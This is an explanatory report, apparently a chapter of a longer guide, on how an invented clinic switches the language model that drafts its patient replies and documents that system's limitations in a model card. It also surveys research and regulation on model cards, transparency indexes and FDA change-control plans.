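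As in the clinic's first trials, a sample of this size will reveal common faults more reliably than a difference in the rate of rare serious errors. The parallel run also shows the real cost, which can be hard to predict from the price per token because models may use different numbers of tokens for the same request. In Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, Sol used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5.

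The clinic can then move patients to the new model in the same stages as at its first launch, from 5% to 25% and then to everyone. This time, it can compare them with patients still on the old model during the same weeks. If errors rise in both groups, the likely cause is a change in the messages or the leaflets, not the new model.

The clinic should keep the old model ready to use for several weeks after the last patients move to the new one, because rare faults may appear only at full volume. It therefore has to finish the switch well before the old model's retirement date. Staff should also recalibrate the model grader on the new model's drafts and restart the monitoring charts, or an expected change in drafting style could look like a fault.

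### Retraining reviewers and resetting review

Reviewers learn where a particular model tends to make mistakes. If the old model often confused two similar medicines, they will have learned to check the names. A new model may get the names right but leave out when to stop taking the medicine, and reviewers will at first still be focused on the names. Their catch rate was measured on the old model's errors, so it may not hold for the new model's.

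This can cancel out much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose the new model reduces the number of clinical drafts with serious errors from 18 a week to 12, but reviewers who used to catch one in three now catch one in six. The number that reach patients falls from 12 a week to 10. It would have fallen to 8 if reviewers had still caught one in three.

Before the switch, the clinic should show reviewers the 20 broken cases and other mistakes from the new model's tests. It should also replace its planted errors with ones the new model made. Neither Verint nor Tursio reports how a switch affected the people who check or use the output, so the case for retraining reviewers is based on reasoning rather than a trial.

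The clinic also has to set its review levels again. Lijo's formula gives a shorter checking time when the error rate falls, but cutting the time as soon as the new model passes its test would be a mistake, because the error rate and the time needed to find an error are both still uncertain. The clinic could keep its current checking time until audits of live drafts support a shorter one. Any kind of message previously exempt from review should return to full review until the new model qualifies for the exemption.

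### Approving changes in advance

The medical director then has to approve the new version, this time considering the broken cases and the fallback as well as the results against each limit. The clinic can agree on the limits and the whole procedure long before it needs a replacement.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this idea for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers must generally seek a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), however, they can include a plan for future changes in their original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, they can make the listed changes without applying again.

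The FDA's 2024 edition of this guidance divides a plan into three parts. In the description, the manufacturer lists the specific changes and the performance each should achieve. In the protocol, it explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the testing will control the risks. The manufacturer should also tell users that the device has such a plan, and later tell them what has changed and how the device now performs.

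A change that does not meet its criteria deviates from the plan. The manufacturer would then probably need a new authorisation before introducing the change, and the FDA could take legal action if the manufacturer went ahead without one.

The guidance is for manufacturers, and its recommendations are not binding. A plan also has to name specific changes, so "switch to whatever model the provider offers next" would probably be too vague. The clinic's drafting service may not be a medical device at all, but the clinic can borrow the structure:

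| Part of the plan | Invented clinic's version |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | A newer snapshot from the same provider, for the same kinds of message |
| Protocol | Full test, paired comparison, two-week parallel run, staged switch |
| Acceptance criteria | Existing release limits; average loss of no more than 2 points; no newly broken emergency case |
| Impact assessment | Risks of unfamiliar errors and longer drafts, with retraining and full review as controls |
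| Notice to users | Reviewers receive a list of changes and sample errors before the switch |

The medical director would still sign off each new model, but would mainly check that the results met criteria agreed months earlier. That could save days when a provider gives only 60 days' notice. A model from a different provider, or a new task such as summarising hospital letters, would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

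## Documenting limits in a model card

By this stage, the example clinic has measured how often its drafts are wrong and how many errors its reviewers catch. A nurse who joins next month won't have seen these results, but she will need to know which drafts to distrust and what to do about them. The clinic can give her this information in a one-page model card.

### Where model cards come from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. The electronics industry already supplied similar datasheets on how components perform under different test conditions. People often discovered faults in machine-learning models only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect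 her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women.

The proposed card has nine parts:

| Part | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version it is and where to send questions |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance |
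| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them and their uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test data, why the developer chose them and how it prepared them |
| Training data | The same details, or basic facts if the data are confidential |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken to reduce them |
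| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, groups missing from the test and advice on use |

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends giving separate results for each relevant group and condition, because an average can hide a serious fault. One of its two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. A much larger share of the program's "smiling" verdicts were wrong for older men than for other groups.

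"Model Cards for Model Reporting" calls for results on combinations of groups, and illustrates why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men.

The clinic's overall error rate could hide a similar difference. Suppose 6% of its Spanish clinical drafts contain a serious error, compared with 2% of the rest. Only 5% of clinical messages are in Spanish, so a card that gave just the overall rate would show 2.2%.

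### Model cards, system cards and a deployer's own card

A provider's model card describes the model. Large providers now often also publish a system card, a much longer document that describes the tests they ran before release and the safeguards they added. Companies don't use the two names consistently. Neither document covers what a deployer adds to the model.

A product built on a documented model may have no model card of its own, even when the same company makes both. *AI System Disclosures*, from the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that Google published a model card for PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot, but had not published one for Bard itself.

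| Document | Who writes it | What it describes | What it leaves out for the clinic's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Provider | The model, its uses and its test results | The clinic's prompt, leaflets and patients |
| System card | Provider | The model with the provider's safeguards, and the safety tests | The same |
| Deployer's card | Clinic | The whole deployed system, including human review | Most details of how the provider trained the model |

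The clinic's users and reviewers need the deployer's card because only the clinic has measured how the system performs on its own messages. Raman and colleagues proposed BenchmarkCards for a different purpose, to describe a test.

The clinic can base its card on the "Model Facts" label for clinical AI, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) published and first used for a model called Sepsis Watch. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* allows anyone to adapt the label, even commercially, if they credit the institute.

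### What published cards leave out

Most of the evidence on model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used a program to identify each card's sections by keyword. It found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses described misuse or unsuitable uses.

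Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them for 67% of the models on the site, with a median length of 238 words. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) sampled 18 cards for popular models and found that 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

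Counts like these measure whether a card covers a topic, but not whether a reader could use the information. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models with public weights in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had dedicated safety fields. But those fields often contained only broad disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without a test procedure or a description of any failure the developer had seen.

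Chae and colleagues compared models within the top 500 and found that the more popular ones did not have more thorough safety documentation. Liang and colleagues had found that popular models had longer cards, but they compared the top 100 with every model on the site. A deployer therefore can't assume that a widely used model is well documented.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop major models on 100 indicators of what each one disclosed about its flagship model. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could respond before the scores became final. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

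The average was 58 in 2024, but this is weak evidence of a decline because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only 9 were unchanged, and the group of companies was different. The 2025 results are better evidence of what companies choose to publish. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of their model's capabilities at release, but only four reported tests of its risks. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to reproduce its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

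### Whether cards change what people do

Researchers know much less about whether anyone uses the cards. Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments. A team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models.

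Downloads of 16 of the models rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the other 26 rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison group's 2.4%. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in this larger batch. Downloads measure interest in a model, so these results don't establish whether the cards stopped anyone from using a model for the wrong task.

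In medicine, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reports that model cards are not yet widely used, and calls for mandatory documents like the leaflets that come with medicines. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* describes interviews with 8 clinicians and 8 AI experts, who discussed three formats, including a model card and the Model Facts label. Interviews can reveal which wording readers find clear, but a clinic would have to observe reviewers at work to find out whether a card helps them catch errors.

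### Writing a limitation that someone can act on

Every language model "may make mistakes", so this warning does not help a reviewer decide what to check. A useful entry has five elements: the condition in which the system fails, what the failure looks like, how often testers saw it, in which test, and what the user should do. The clinic could replace the vague warning with an entry like this invented one:

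> If a patient's record omits a medicine, or a leaflet is out of date, the draft may wrongly state that two medicines are safe together. This happened in 2 of 30 test cases with faulty information (version 1.4, May 2026). Before approving any reply about combining medicines, ask the patient what other medicines they take. If the record is incomplete, send the question to the pharmacist.

A reviewer usually can't tell that a record is incomplete, but she can recognise a reply about combining medicines, so the instruction applies to every such reply. It also gives her a specific task, unlike "check carefully", which she would probably say she already does.

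The count is more informative than a percentage alone, because 6.7% could come from 30 cases or 3,000. The entry must also name the test, so that readers don't mistake a result from deliberately altered records and leaflets for the error rate in live use.

The model card should also state the uncertainty in good results. For the administrative drafts, "0 errors in 50 drafts, so the error rate could still be as high as 7%" is more honest than "no errors found". If the clinic has never tested messages with photographs, it should list that as a gap and tell staff to answer those messages without a model-written draft.

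Liang and colleagues mention a Hugging Face study in which users found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. A deployer that has run its own tests should find these sections easier, because it has real failures to describe. It should put the most harmful failures first and move minor ones to a separate list, since a reviewer is unlikely to remember 30 warnings.

### What current rules require

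Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring usable limitations. Providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover:

- the system's intended purpose
- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy, or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
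- where appropriate, performance for the specific groups of people on whom deployers will use the system

Article 13 is among the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, like the one used for the clinic's drafts. Article 53 requires providers of these models to give companies that build systems on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers, published in July 2025, includes a standard documentation form with entries for the model's intended uses and the kinds of system that developers can build it into. Signatories also agree to answer requests for further information about capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. They do not have to make the form public, so an organisation that builds its own system may need to ask for it.

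California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to report error rates for ordinary tasks such as answering patients' questions.

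The US federal government has proposed to stop requiring model cards for clinical software. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. These include the tool's intended use, known risks and limits, validation and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

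Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule removes the requirement. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts starting on 1 January 2027. Healthcare Dive reported that the agency had argued that the requirements it proposed to cut were already well established, duplicated other rules or overburdened companies. With the requirement gone, an American clinic that buys such a tool may have to ask for this information in its contract.

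### Keeping the card accurate and in use

One practical criticism of model cards is that they quickly go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues' other sample card covered a program that scores online comments for toxicity. The program's first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth performed much more evenly across such words. The researchers concluded that developers should update the card with every release. Yet six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index did not disclose how they number and retire versions.

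Each result on the clinic's card needs its own date, because someone could update one figure and leave the others, and a single date at the top would not show which had changed. A result from an earlier version of the system also needs that version's number. The clinic's software could also block the launch of a new version until someone has approved a card with the same version number.

Model cards can also become marketing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' integrity and doubted that a standard format could prevent misleading claims. At the clinic, the manager who argued for buying the system would be a poor choice to describe its faults. The clinicians who scored the drafts should supply the results, and the medical director should approve the card. The card also needs a named owner to answer questions and keep it up to date, with a deputy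 in case the owner leaves.

A provider's card may also describe a different model from the one customers receive. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders verify that the two match. The clinic's own results avoid part of this problem because they come from testing the system it uses, though the provider could still change something afterwards. The clinic should label any result it copies from the provider's card as the provider's claim.

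Even an accurate card helps only if people read it, so the clinic can show each warning beside the drafts it concerns. For example, when a message mentions two medicines, the screen could display "Ask what else the patient takes". Staff would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every draft.

The clinic can test whether the warnings work by planting errors in drafts. With 60 of these drafts before the change and 60 after, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 33% to 58%, but it would probably miss a rise to 40%.

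### The clinic's completed card

The clinic's system originally failed 7 of the 70 dangerous cases, which was too many for release. Suppose staff fixed the fault, replaced the cases they had used to find it and repeated the whole test. Version 1.4 failed only 1 of 70, which was within the limit, and its other results did not change. After launch, reviewers caught only 20 of 60 planted errors and did not reach the 90% that the clinic requires for emergencies, so clinicians now answer possible emergencies without using a draft. The card gives 95% intervals in brackets, and everything on it is invented:

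| Patient message drafts | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Card updated | 1 December 2026 |
| Owner | J. Morgan, lead nurse; approved by the medical director |
| Model | Hosted model, fixed snapshot; exact name in the system's settings |
| Use it for | Drafting replies in English or Spanish for trained staff to check, edit and send |
| Do not use it for | Possible emergencies, changes of dose, messages with photographs or sending replies automatically |
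| Required review | Every clinical draft, for about 6 minutes; 5% of administrative drafts |
| Serious errors in clinical drafts, before review | Silent trial, May 2026: 6 of 300, or 2.0% (0.9% to 4.3%). Audits, September to November 2026: 26 of 1,200, or 2.2% (1.5% to 3.2%) |
| Serious errors in administrative drafts, before review | Test, May 2026: 0 of 50 (0% to 7.1%) |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught | September to November 2026: 20 of 60, or 33% (23% to 46%) |
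| Serious errors reaching patients | About 9 a week in clinical replies, if reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones |
| Serious errors in replies written without drafts | Silent trial, May 2026: 9 of 300, or 3.0% (1.6% to 5.6%) |

The second half of the page lists the main limitations:

| When | The draft may | How often, and in which test | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient mentions an emergency symptom late in a message about something else | Omit the advice to seek emergency care | 1 of 70 dangerous cases, May 2026; staff chose the cases, so this is not a live rate | Read the patient's whole message before the draft. If it mentions a symptom on the emergency list, discard the draft and telephone the patient |
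| The record omits a medicine, or the leaflet is out of date | State that two medicines are safe together | 2 of 30 cases with faulty information, May 2026 | Ask what else the patient takes, and send the question to the pharmacist if the record is incomplete |
| The message is in Spanish | Contain a serious error more often than other drafts | 6 of 100 in an extra audit, September to November 2026 (2.8% to 12.5%) | Pass the draft to a Spanish-speaking clinician |
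| The message includes a photograph | Fail in unknown ways | Not tested | Write the reply without a draft |

The estimate of 9 errors a week comes from 600 drafts a week, an error rate of 2.2% and reviewers who miss two-thirds of the errors. Staff can compare this figure, which may look alarming on a card, with the about 18 errors a week expected if replies were written without drafts.

J. Morgan has to update the card when any of the following happens. Until new results are available, she marks the affected figures as out of date and leaves them visible.

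- The clinic changes the model, prompt, settings, filter or source of its leaflets.
- The provider announces a retirement date or a change to the service around the model.
- Staff start using the drafts for a new kind of message, language or group of patients.
- An audit alarm goes off, or a serious error reaches a patient.
- A new round of planted errors gives a different catch rate.
- The clinic changes which drafts staff must review or how long they should spend on each.
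- Someone reports a failure that the card does not cover.
- Three months have passed since the last update.
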